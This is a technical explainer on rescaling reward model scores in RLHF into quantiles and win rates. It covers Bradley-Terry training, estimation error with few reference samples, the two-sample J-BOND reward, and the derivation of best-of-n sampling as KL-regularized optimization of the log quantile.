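# Rank, quantile and win-rate calibration of reward model scores

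## From reward model scores to ranks, quantiles and win rates

Rank, quantile and win-rate calibration are methods for rescaling the scores used to train language models. Developers usually train a chat model to predict text and follow instructions first. They then have it respond to prompts, score the responses, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores come from a second network, the reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

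A reward model's scores have no natural unit. A score of 3 may mark an excellent response to one prompt and a poor response to another. The methods covered here therefore replace a response's score with the share of a fixed model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. This fixed model is called the reference policy, and is normally the model as it stood when this stage of training began. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a language model choosing its words.)

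### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and, independently, to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the version that language model developers use. It writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), and divides top and bottom by exp(r_i):

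P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Each training example consists of a prompt, the response that the judge chose and the response that the judge rejected. The loss for that example is

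−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training on this loss pushes the two scores towards the right order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on score differences.

### The constant that training leaves free

Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Suppose someone takes a finished reward model and adds to every score a number C(x) that depends on the prompt alone. For any pair of responses to prompt x,

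[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The constant cancels, so every predicted preference and the total training loss stay unchanged. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) say that the data do not identify the reward function, in the statistical sense. Raising all scores on cooking questions by 10 and lowering all scores on legal questions by 4 would give a reward model that fits the comparisons equally well.

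Scores in a sports league have the same freedom, but only one constant is free when matches link all the players, directly or through common opponents. Statisticians remove it by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Preference data resemble thousands of tiny leagues, one for each prompt, that never play one another. This separation is a habit of data collection, not a mathematical requirement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that judges could also compare responses to different prompts.

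A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on similar prompts. Prompts are therefore somewhat less separate than the comparison to leagues suggests. *ResponseRank* (2025) limits meaningful score comparisons to items connected by similar training comparisons.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than within them. The share ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but was about zero for human ratings on the same prompts. This means the reward models gave responses to some prompts higher scores on average than responses to others, while the human raters found them about equally good on average.

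Some of that drift is informative. On a second dataset, where human ratings did vary by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses from the whole pool, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction made the selected responses worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained only on pairwise preferences, whose loss function did not reward a correct score level. The level of a raw score is therefore unreliable but still carries some information, which methods that use only positions within a prompt discard.

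### The objective that the scores feed

With a reward model in hand, developers train a new policy π to earn high scores without straying far from the reference policy π_ref. For each prompt they maximize

(average score of π's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets π move further from π_ref.

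This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). When we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels, leaving β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ maximizes the objective.

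The free constant doesn't change this optimum, because adding C(x) to the scores multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma that reward functions differing only by such a shift lead to the same optimal policy. The constant does matter when anyone compares scores across prompts or applies a nonlinear function to them before training. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had to subtract a reference score for each prompt before flattening very high scores.

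Differences in the spread of scores are a problem even at the exact optimum, because the same β changes the response probabilities much more on some prompts than on others. Suppose two prompts have five reference responses each. The responses to prompt A score −2.1, −1.9, −1.8, −1.4 and −1.0, and those to prompt B score 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 9.0. With β = 1, training raises the odds of the best response against the worst by a factor of exp(1.1), or about 3, on prompt A and by a factor of exp(6), or about 400, on prompt B.

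The spread of raw scores is real information if the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the reward model gets large gaps right, but there is reason to doubt the second condition. Under the formula, a lead of 6 means that judges would prefer the top response 99.8 percent of the time, and a lead of 1.1 means 75 percent. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one response beats a benchmark response 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a learned model can hardly estimate it, yet with β = 1, training on the raw scores favours the second response by an extra factor of ten. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further and question whether a true numerical reward exists at all when the only evidence for it is pairwise choices, which in their view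 may support only an order.

### Quantile reward and win rate

Keeping the order and dropping the rest leads to the central definition. The quantile reward of a response is the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy to the same prompt scores no higher:

u(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), with y′ drawn from π_ref

A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of reference responses. In statistical terms, u is the cumulative distribution function of the reference scores, evaluated at the response's score. In practice, developers estimate u by sampling a limited number of reference responses and computing the fraction that score no higher than the response, then train on that estimate.

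The win rate compares whole policies. The win rate of π against π_ref is the probability that a response sampled from π gets a higher reward model score than one sampled from π_ref for the same prompt, plus half the probability of a tie. A policy's win rate against itself is one half.

These two quantities are the same thing at different levels. To compute a win rate, one can first hold the response y from π fixed and ask how often it beats a random reference response. Leaving ties aside, the answer is u(x, y). Averaging over all the responses that π might produce then gives the win rate:

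win rate of π against π_ref = average of u(x, y) over y drawn from π

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves the identity and shows that replacing r with u in the KL-regularized objective, with no other change, makes the objective equal to the win rate minus the KL penalty. An average quantile reward of 0.7 means that the policy wins 70 percent of its pairings, whereas an average raw score of 2.4 has no such interpretation. The win rate is still measured by a single reward model. *InfAlign* used a separate, larger model as the judge for evaluation.

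The literature has two conventions for ties. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses "no higher than", as in the definition above, which counts a tie in full. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half, which makes the average of u equal the win rate even when there are ties. Counting ties in full makes the average exceed the win rate by half the probability of a tie. This difference is negligible when ties are rare, as they usually are for a reward model that produces decimals.

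The two ways of counting ties give different results when scores take few values. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the reference policy passes 10 percent of the time. Under "no higher than", a pass gets u = 1 and a fail gets 0.9, because 90 percent of reference responses also fail. With ties counted as half, a pass gets 0.95 and a fail gets 0.45. The gap between a pass and a fail is therefore 0.1 under "no higher than" and 0.5 with half-ties. With half-ties the gap is 0.5 however hard the task is, but under "no higher than" it equals the reference policy's pass rate, so it shrinks on the tasks the model has yet to learn. The constant gap also explains Sriraman and Block's remark that the win rate and the expected reward coincide up to a constant factor for pass-or-fail rewards, because with half-ties each extra percentage point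 of passes adds half a point to the win rate.

### Order, rescaling and the uniform distribution

The case for the quantile reward rests on three facts, each with a short proof.

**Order within a prompt.** The transform never reverses the reward model's preference between two responses to the same prompt, but it can turn a preference into a tie. Suppose y scores at least as high as z on prompt x. Every reference response that scores no higher than z also scores no higher than y, so the count for y is at least as large as the count for z, and u(x, y) ≥ u(x, z). The two responses receive the same u if no reference response scores between them.

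**Invariance to rescaling.** Let m be any strictly increasing function, such as doubling, adding 7, or taking the exponential. Then r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) holds exactly when m(r(x, y′)) ≤ m(r(x, y)) holds, so rescaling leaves the same reference responses in the count and u does not change. The function may differ from prompt to prompt, because each count involves only one prompt. Shifting by C(x) is one such function, so reward models that differ only by free constants have the same quantile reward. Balashankar and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because the exact scores do not matter as long as the reward model has learned which of two responses is better. Errors in the order do carry over to the quantile reward.

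**Uniform quantiles for reference responses.** If scores vary continuously, so that no single score has a positive probability, the quantiles of reference responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For any fraction α between 0 and 1, there is a score s that a share α of reference responses does not exceed. A fresh reference response has u ≤ α exactly when it scores s or less, which happens with probability α. The argument works for any prompt, reward model and reference policy.

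Quantile rewards make prompts comparable in training because they are uniformly distributed under the reference policy. On every prompt they have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, and the normalizer Z(x) in the optimal policy depends only on β. With β = 1, the optimal policy can raise one response's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of exp(1), about 2.7, on any prompt. Matrenok and colleagues note that this lets developers compare values of β across tasks whose original rewards had quite different scales.

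Because text is discrete, no language model strictly satisfies the continuity assumption. Balashankar and colleagues regard it as a good approximation when each response is improbable, which is true of most long answers. The assumption fails outright in the programming example, where the quantile reward of a reference response takes only the values 0.9 and 1 under the "no higher than" rule. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the distribution directly instead of assuming it is uniform.

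### Two prompts and a scatter plot

Suppose the model in training produces one new response to each of prompts A and B. The response to A scores −1.5 and the response to B scores 3.25. For each prompt, three of the five reference responses score no higher than the new response, so both new responses get 3/5, although their raw scores are 4.75 points apart.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
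| Reference scores | −2.1, −1.9, −1.8, −1.4, −1.0 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 9.0 |
| Score of the new response | −1.5 | 3.25 |
| Score minus the reference mean | +0.14 | −1.07 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +0.36 | −0.46 |
| Quantile reward | 3/5 | 3/5 |

The middle rows show how subtracting the mean differs from taking the quantile. On prompt B, the single score of 9.0 raises the mean to 4.32, so a response that beats most of the others still gets a negative value after the mean is subtracted. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves it negative. The quantile does not depend on how large the outlier is, so responses to B scoring 3.4 and 8.9 both receive 4/5. This loses useful information if the difference in scores reflects a real difference in quality.

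The five reference responses also illustrate the tie rules. If each is compared with all five, including itself, the "no higher than" rule gives 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1, which average 0.6. Counting ties as half gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.5, the win rate a policy should have against itself.

Prompts A and B are invented, but Balashankar and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real reward model. They had trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, which contains dialogues in which people marked the better of two replies. They drew ten random prompts from the test set, sampled 100 responses to each from the reference policy, and plotted each response's score against its rank among the hundred. They would call a model perfectly calibrated if all the points fell on the diagonal, where score and rank are equal. For most prompts, the points were far from the diagonal,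 and the distance varied from prompt to prompt.

The variation among prompts matters more than the distance from the diagonal. Bradley-Terry training produces scores on an unbounded scale and doesn't train them to match ranks between 0 and 1, so some distance is expected. If all ten prompts had followed the same curve, a single fixed formula could have converted scores into ranks. They didn't, so the conversion needs reference responses for each prompt. Ten prompts and one reward model are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the large between-prompt variation that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in six other models.

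### What "calibration" means here

In most of machine learning, a model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses the word in that sense. Its experiments trained a small language model with a reward meant as a probability of correctness, and checked that reward against an answer key on 25,600 samples per run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry score, by contrast, has no probabilistic meaning on its own, and that reliable confidence values require a further calibration step.

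A quantile reward of 0.9 means that a response scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so it would change with a stronger or weaker reference policy. A high quantile reward does not show that the response is correct. If all the reference responses to a hard mathematics problem are wrong, a new response that is also wrong can still outscore them all and receive a quantile reward of 1.

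## Estimating a quantile from a limited number of reference samples

A language model can produce far too many responses for anyone to score them all, so developers estimate the quantile reward by counting over K reference responses to the prompt:

û(x, y) = (number of reference responses yᵢ with r(x, yᵢ) ≤ r(x, y)) / K

Published choices of K differ widely. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, in which n responses are drawn and the one with the highest score is kept. It used 16 samples per prompt during training. Balashankar and colleagues used 100, and Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20.

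The samples have to follow the reference policy's own probabilities, which a temperature of 1 leaves unchanged. Chat systems often use a lower temperature, which favours the most likely words and makes responses more alike. Matrenok and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. In their early experiments with a lower temperature, the reference scores varied less and the trained model was worse.

### How large the error is

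Each comparison with a reference response works like a coin that lands heads with probability u, the true quantile. The estimate û is the share of heads in K tosses. Its average over repeated draws is exactly u, and its standard error is

√( u(1 − u) / K )

For a response at the median, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.5 with one reference sample, 0.125 with 16 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

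The standard error shrinks towards both ends of the scale, but more slowly than the distance to the end. At u = 0.99 and K = 100 it is 0.01, as large as the gap between the response's quantile and a perfect 1. For the standard error to be a quarter of the gap, a developer needs about 144 samples when the gap is 0.1 and about 1,600 when it is 0.01.

Balashankar and colleagues also bound the worst error over all possible responses to a prompt, using an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1956. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference samples,

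largest |û(x, y) − u(x, y)| over all y ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2K) )

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is 0.136 at K = 100 and 0.34 at K = 16. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 samples. The bound has to hold for every response at once, so it is wider than the usual 95 percent margin for a single response at the median, which is about 0.098 at K = 100. The confidence level applies to each prompt separately, so with thousands of prompts some errors will exceed the bound. The bound is also the same everywhere on the scale, but an error of 0.136 is much more serious at the top, where it could hide the difference between a response at 0.87 and the best response.

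If the developer stores the reference samples for a prompt and reuses them for every response, the errors in the quantile estimates are correlated. An unusually high-scoring set of references lowers every estimate for that prompt. This doesn't change the order of responses to the same prompt, but it can put responses to different prompts in the wrong order.

Small errors also grow when a method raises the quantile to a power. Best-of-n sampling weights a response in proportion to u^(n−1), where u is its quantile, and Sessa and colleagues warn that a larger n makes the target more sensitive to errors in the quantile. For a response at the median, with n = 8 and K = 16, an estimate one standard error too high is 0.625, which makes the weight 1.25⁷, or 4.8, times its true value, while an estimate one standard error too low is 0.375, which makes it 0.13 times its true value.

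### Coarse steps, zero counts and saturation

With K samples, û can take only K + 1 values. At K = 3 the values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and at K = 1 the reward is either 0 or 1. Responses at u = 0.90 and u = 0.95 receive the same estimate if no reference score falls between theirs. The probability of this is 0.95^K, which is 44 percent at K = 16 and 0.6 percent at K = 100.

Coarse steps in û do little harm if training uses û itself and draws fresh references each time. The average of û is u at any K, so even a single comparison pushes the model in the right direction on average, though with a lot of noise. This no longer holds if training uses a nonlinear transform of û, such as the logarithm, because the average of log û is not log u.

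The logarithm has a worse problem at the bottom of the scale, where a response that scores below all K references has û = 0 and log û is minus infinity. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference policy, so its response is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore comes last with probability 1/(K + 1), or 1 in 17 when K = 16.

A developer can avoid the infinity by setting a minimum for the estimated quantile, but how strongly training punishes the worst responses then depends on that minimum. A minimum of 1/17 gives a reward of −2.8 and a minimum of 1/32 gives −3.5, while a response with a true quantile of 0.001 should receive −6.9. Sessa and colleagues write the reward for their first experiments as û, without the logarithm, although their theory calls for log u and a later passage uses log û. If the reward is û, it stays finite when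 the count is zero.

At the other end of the scale, every response that beats all K references gets û = 1, however good it is. This saturation worsens as training succeeds. Suppose the model has become as good as best-of-n sampling from the reference policy. The quantiles of its responses then have the density n·u^(n−1), which is the density of the largest of n uniform draws. A response at quantile u beats all K references with probability u^K, so the share of responses that do so is

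∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · u^K du = n / (n + K)

The same result follows without calculus. If we draw n + K responses from the reference policy, the best of the first n beats the other K exactly when the best of all n + K is among the first n, which has probability n/(n + K). Setting K = 1 gives the win rate, n/(n + 1).

| Model as good as | Win rate | Saturated at K = 3 | Saturated at K = 16 | Saturated at K = 100 |
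|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy (n = 1) | 50% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Best of 4 | 80% | 57% | 20% | 4% |
| Best of 16 | 94% | 84% | 50% | 14% |
| Best of 64 | 98% | 96% | 80% | 39% |

With K = 16 references, half of a model's responses get the top reward once its win rate reaches 94 percent, which is the win rate of a model as good as best-of-16. For a model as good as best-of-n, keeping that share to one in ten takes 9n references, or 144 when n = 16.

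Having few references matters less if they are sampled fresh each time than if they are stored. With fresh references, a response at u = 0.95 beats all 16 of them 44 percent of the time, and a response at u = 0.99 does so 85 percent of the time. The better response therefore scores higher on average, and the difference can show up over many training steps. With stored references, the best one sets a fixed ceiling for the prompt, on average at quantile 16/17, or 0.94. Repeating the prompt cannot teach the model to prefer one response above that ceiling to another. The model can learn such a preference only from other prompts, which have different ceilings.

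Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the model has improved far beyond the reference policy. They suggest training in rounds and updating the reference policy between them.

### A penalty from two reference samples

Generating text is the slowest part of this kind of training, according to Sessa and colleagues, so for the practical version of their method, J-BOND, they cut the number of reference samples to two. With K = 2, û can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and its logarithm minus infinity, −0.69 or 0. They judged this too noisy to be useful and replaced it with a simpler rule:

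reward = −log 16 (about −2.77) if the response scores below both reference samples, and 0 otherwise

The number 16 comes from matching the ideal reward, log u, at the median. Call the penalty α. A reference sample beats a response at quantile u with probability 1 − u, and two independent samples both beat it with probability (1 − u)². The average reward is therefore α(1 − u)². At u = 0.5 this should equal log 0.5, so

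α · (0.5)² = log 0.5, which gives α = 4 · log 0.5 = −log 16

The rule can match log u at the median because it has one free number. Elsewhere the match varies:

| True quantile u | Ideal reward, log u | Average two-sample reward, −log(16)·(1 − u)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.028 |

Between u = 0.1 and the median, the two-sample reward and the logarithm stay within 0.2 of each other. At the bottom, the two-sample reward levels off near −2.77 while the logarithm keeps falling, so J-BOND penalizes a terrible response only a little more than a bad one. At the top, the two-sample reward is nearly flat, and moving a response from u = 0.9 to u = 0.99 gains 0.027, compared with 0.095 under the logarithm. The two-sample rule thus keeps the shape that Sessa and colleagues wanted, with most of the pressure on avoiding bad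 responses, but is even flatter than the logarithm among good ones.

The average reward over all the model's responses is −2.77 times the probability that a response ranks below both of its two reference responses. A response that beats one of the two gets the same reward as one that beats both. Sessa and colleagues tried giving a separate reward to responses that beat only one, and saw no gain.

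A single draw is still very noisy. For a response at the median, the reward is −2.77 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is −0.69 and its standard deviation is 1.20. J-BOND relies on averaging over many prompts and training steps.

### Learning the quantile with a classifier

Counting treats every prompt as a fresh problem, even when a similar prompt has already revealed how reference scores are spread. Sessa and colleagues therefore tested a network that predicts the quantile. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs the probability that a new reference response would score no higher. Each training example needs only one reference response y′, and the loss is the standard one for a yes-or-no classifier:

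−log p(x, y) if r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y), and −log(1 − p(x, y)) otherwise

This loss, averaged over many reference responses, is lowest when p(x, y) equals the true quantile. The network is trained only on the outcomes of single comparisons, so it has to estimate quantiles by pooling those outcomes across similar prompts and responses.

The test used XSum, a dataset for summarizing news articles, with a reward model that checks whether the summary follows from the article. The quantile network started as a copy of the reference policy and was trained alongside the summarization model, which was learning to match best-of-8 sampling. With one reference sample per prompt, the summarization model came about as close to the best-of-8 distribution as it had with the counting estimate, and reached similar log quantiles.

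The result comes from one task, and the measurement was itself a count over 32 reference samples. If a model matches best-of-8, a fifth of its responses would beat all 32, so the evaluation could not have shown how well the network ranks the best ones. The network's input is also the text of a response and not its score, so it can order two responses differently from the reward model, which a count over shared references cannot do. Sessa and colleagues call their version naive and suggest forcing the predictions to follow the order of the scores.

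They also suggest assuming that the reference scores follow a particular shape, such as a bell curve, so that a developer only has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each prompt. For prompt A in the earlier example, a bell curve fitted to the five reference scores puts the new response at quantile 0.64, close to the counted 3/5. The curve also distinguishes between scores of −0.9 and −0.5, placing them at 0.97 and 0.998, while counting gives both a quantile of 1 because they beat all five references. On prompt B, the outlying score of 9.0 pulls the fitted curve upwards, which lowers the new response's quantile from 3/5 to 0.32. A nonlinear rescaling of the scores, such as taking the exponential, changes the fitted quantiles but not the counted ones, while shifting or doubling all the scores changes neither.

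### How many samples training needs

Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference samples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a dataset of synthetic chat prompts, and measured the average score of its responses to held-out prompts. They used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to score responses for training and evaluation. The results depended on where the training responses came from.

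More reference samples steadily improved the trained model when the reference policy had written the training responses. When a stronger model had written them, one or three samples were nearly enough. Matrenok and colleagues explain that a stronger model's responses score in the thin upper tail of the reference distribution, where extra samples do little to sharpen the estimate. Responses from the reference policy score where the reference scores are dense, so each additional sample helps to estimate their quantiles.

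Even one reference sample can be surprisingly informative when good and bad responses have very different quantiles. In the preference data that Matrenok and colleagues used for training on ready-made responses, the average quantile was about 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. Comparing each response with a single reference sample would therefore give a reward of 1 to about 91 percent of the preferred responses and 45 percent of the rejected ones.

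The results also depended on the KL penalty weight β. At β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's own responses overtook training on the stronger model's responses with relatively few reference samples, and its lead grew as more were added. At β = 0.003, which lets the model move much further from the reference policy, training on the stronger model's responses gave the best results of all, and training on the reference policy's own responses needed many reference samples to come close.

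A threshold in their method may explain this. At the start of training, the method raises a response's probability only if the response's quantile exceeds a value that depends on β, about 0.77 for β = 0.1 and 0.98 for β = 0.003. With 20 reference samples, the highest estimate below 1 is 0.95, so at β = 0.003 a response would have to beat all 20 to pass. This requirement to beat every sample holds until there are at least 58 samples.

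In their main experiments, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference sample per prompt for Magpie-Air, three for UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with weaker responses, and 20 for programming problems from LeetCode. With the single sample on Magpie-Air, the Llama model's average ArmoRM score rose from 0.165 to 0.197. Its length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 chat test rose from 23.0 to 50.6 percent. These runs show that a crude quantile estimate can support a large improvement, at least when the training responses are good. The evidence on how the number of reference samples affects results is weaker. Repeating the training was too expensive, so the error bars reflect only the variation across three rounds of evaluation.

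On LeetCode, the 20 reference responses were also the training responses, so no separate training set had to be generated. Each response is therefore one of its own references, and its estimated quantile is at least 1/20, never zero. For a response with true quantile u, the average estimate is (1 + 19u)/20, which is too high by at most 0.05.

### What the samples cost

If the reference policy stays fixed, developers can generate and score the reference responses once, before training begins. They need to store only K scores per prompt, and looking up a quantile then takes almost no compute. Most of the compute goes to generating the responses. Magpie-Air has about 98,000 training prompts, so K = 1 takes 98,000 reference responses and K = 100 would take 9.8 million.

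Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration with K = 100 takes about 29 percent of total training time, measured in computation. They assume that a backward pass, which works out how to change the model's weights, takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one forward and one backward pass together equal three forward passes. Training went through the data the equivalent of 80 times. Each prompt therefore took 100 forward passes for calibration and the equivalent of 80 × 3 = 240 for training, and 100/340 is about 29 percent.

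The share of computation spent on reference samples depends heavily on the length of training. With the same accounting and a single pass through the data, 100 reference samples would take 97 percent of the computation. Matrenok and colleagues trained for a single pass on two responses per prompt, in which case one reference sample would take about 14 percent and three would take about 33 percent. They don't report this share, but they note that the work is easy to divide among many machines, and in early experiments they generated up to 200 responses per prompt. Counting passes through the model probably understates the time reference samples take, since a model writes a response one token at a time but can process a finished response all at once.

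Drawing fresh reference samples requires more generation over a long run than reusing stored ones. Sixteen new samples per prompt on each of 80 passes would total 1,280, compared with 100 stored samples. But a method that updates the reference policy during training generally has to draw fresh samples, because stored scores come from a policy it no longer uses. J-BOND is such a method. It draws two reference samples per prompt, so each training step generates only three responses per prompt.

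## Why best-of-n sampling amounts to optimizing the log quantile

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, so it needs no training. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the reward model affects it only through quantiles. A short calculation shows that best-of-n amounts to optimizing the log of the quantile.

### From n draws to a reward of log u

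Suppose first that ties and repeated responses are rare enough to ignore, and take a response y with quantile u. The first draw is y with probability π_ref(y | x), and each of the other n − 1 draws scores lower with probability u. The chance that y comes first and wins is therefore π_ref(y | x) · u^(n−1). The same holds for each of the n positions, so best-of-n returns y with probability

π_n(y | x) = n · u(x, y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y | x)

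With n = 4, the multiplier n·u^(n−1) is 4 at the top of the scale, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at u = 0.1. It passes 1 at u = 0.63, so best-of-4 raises the probability only of responses that outscore more than 63 percent of reference responses.

The KL-regularized objective has the solution π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Since u^(n−1) = exp((n−1) · log u), the best-of-n distribution has exactly this form, with

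r = log u,  β = 1/(n−1),  Z = 1/n

Best-of-n sampling is the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile. Sessa and colleagues point out that n sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty's weight β is 1 for best-of-2, 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/15 for best-of-16.

### When the same response comes up twice

The formula is inaccurate when n draws are likely to contain the same response more than once. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely, and one is better. With n = 4, the formula gives the better response a probability of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The true probability is 15/16, because best-of-4 returns the worse response only when all four draws produce it.

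Sessa and colleagues give an exact formula. Write p≤ for the share of reference responses that score no higher than y, and p< for the share that score strictly lower. Then

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · p≤^(n−1) · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)),  with q = p< / p≤

The probability that y first appears at position i and is selected is p<^(i−1) · π_ref(y) · p≤^(n−i), because the i − 1 earlier draws must score strictly lower than y and the n − i later draws must score no higher. Summing over i from 1 to n gives the formula. This assumes that no two different responses have the same score, or that a fixed rule breaks such ties.

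The sum in brackets replaces the factor n and lies between 1 and n. For the better of the two responses above, q is 1/2 and the sum is 1.875, which gives 0.5 × 1.875 = 15/16, as it should. For a median response with a probability of one in a million, the sum at n = 16 is only about 0.0002 less than 16. The correction therefore matters for prompts with short answers, such as a name or a number, and hardly at all for long text. It also matters for the lowest-scoring response to any prompt, whose sum is 1, but best-of-n almost never returns that response. Sessa and colleagues found that the correction made no significant difference in training and left it out.

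### Win rate and KL divergence

The density n·u^(n−1) gives the win rate n/(n + 1) again, as the average quantile ∫₀¹ u · n·u^(n−1) du. It also gives the KL divergence, which is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Integration by parts gives that average:

∫₀¹ log u · n·u^(n−1) du = −1/n

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-4 thus has a win rate of 80 percent and a KL divergence of 0.636, regardless of the prompt or the reward model.

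Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many possible responses, although researchers have often quoted it as an equality. The true divergence is strictly smaller than the formula's value whenever n exceeds 1 and the top-scoring response has positive probability. The two are equal only in the idealized case where scores vary continuously.

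For the prompt with two equally likely responses, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 4 the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.84.

For long responses the gap is usually negligible. If no response has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. The win-rate formula n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound, and the true win rate is at most (n−1)δ/2 below it. With two equally likely responses, the win rate can't exceed 75 percent, because the better response ties with half of all reference responses.

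They also compared the formula with the actual divergence for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a few hand-picked prompts. For prompts that leave little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far off even at n of about 20. They propose an estimator that uses the reference policy's probability ε for the selected response. It is close to the usual formula when nε is small and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. Published graphs that plot win rate against the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the reference policy, which makes it look slightly worse than it is.

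### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

A developer may want the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. With u as the reward, the KL-regularized objective is the win rate minus the KL penalty, and its solution is

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z

No policy with the same KL divergence as π⋆ can have a higher win rate, because it would have a higher value of the objective that π⋆ maximizes. The identity transform, which trains on u itself, therefore maximizes win rate for a given KL divergence.

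Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work out what this optimum costs. Because u is uniform under the reference policy, its density under π⋆ is c·exp(cu)/(exp(c) − 1), where c = 1/β. The win rate and the KL divergence follow by integration:

win rate = 1/(1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c · (win rate) − log((exp(c) − 1)/c)

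For a win rate of 0.8, c has to be about 4.80, and the KL divergence is then 0.617. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate at 0.636, about 3 percent more. The formulas give the comparison for other values of n:

| n | Win rate | KL of best-of-n | Lowest possible KL | c = 1/β at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.173 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 | 4.80 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.204 | 1.197 | 8.99 |
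| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 1.833 | 17.0 |

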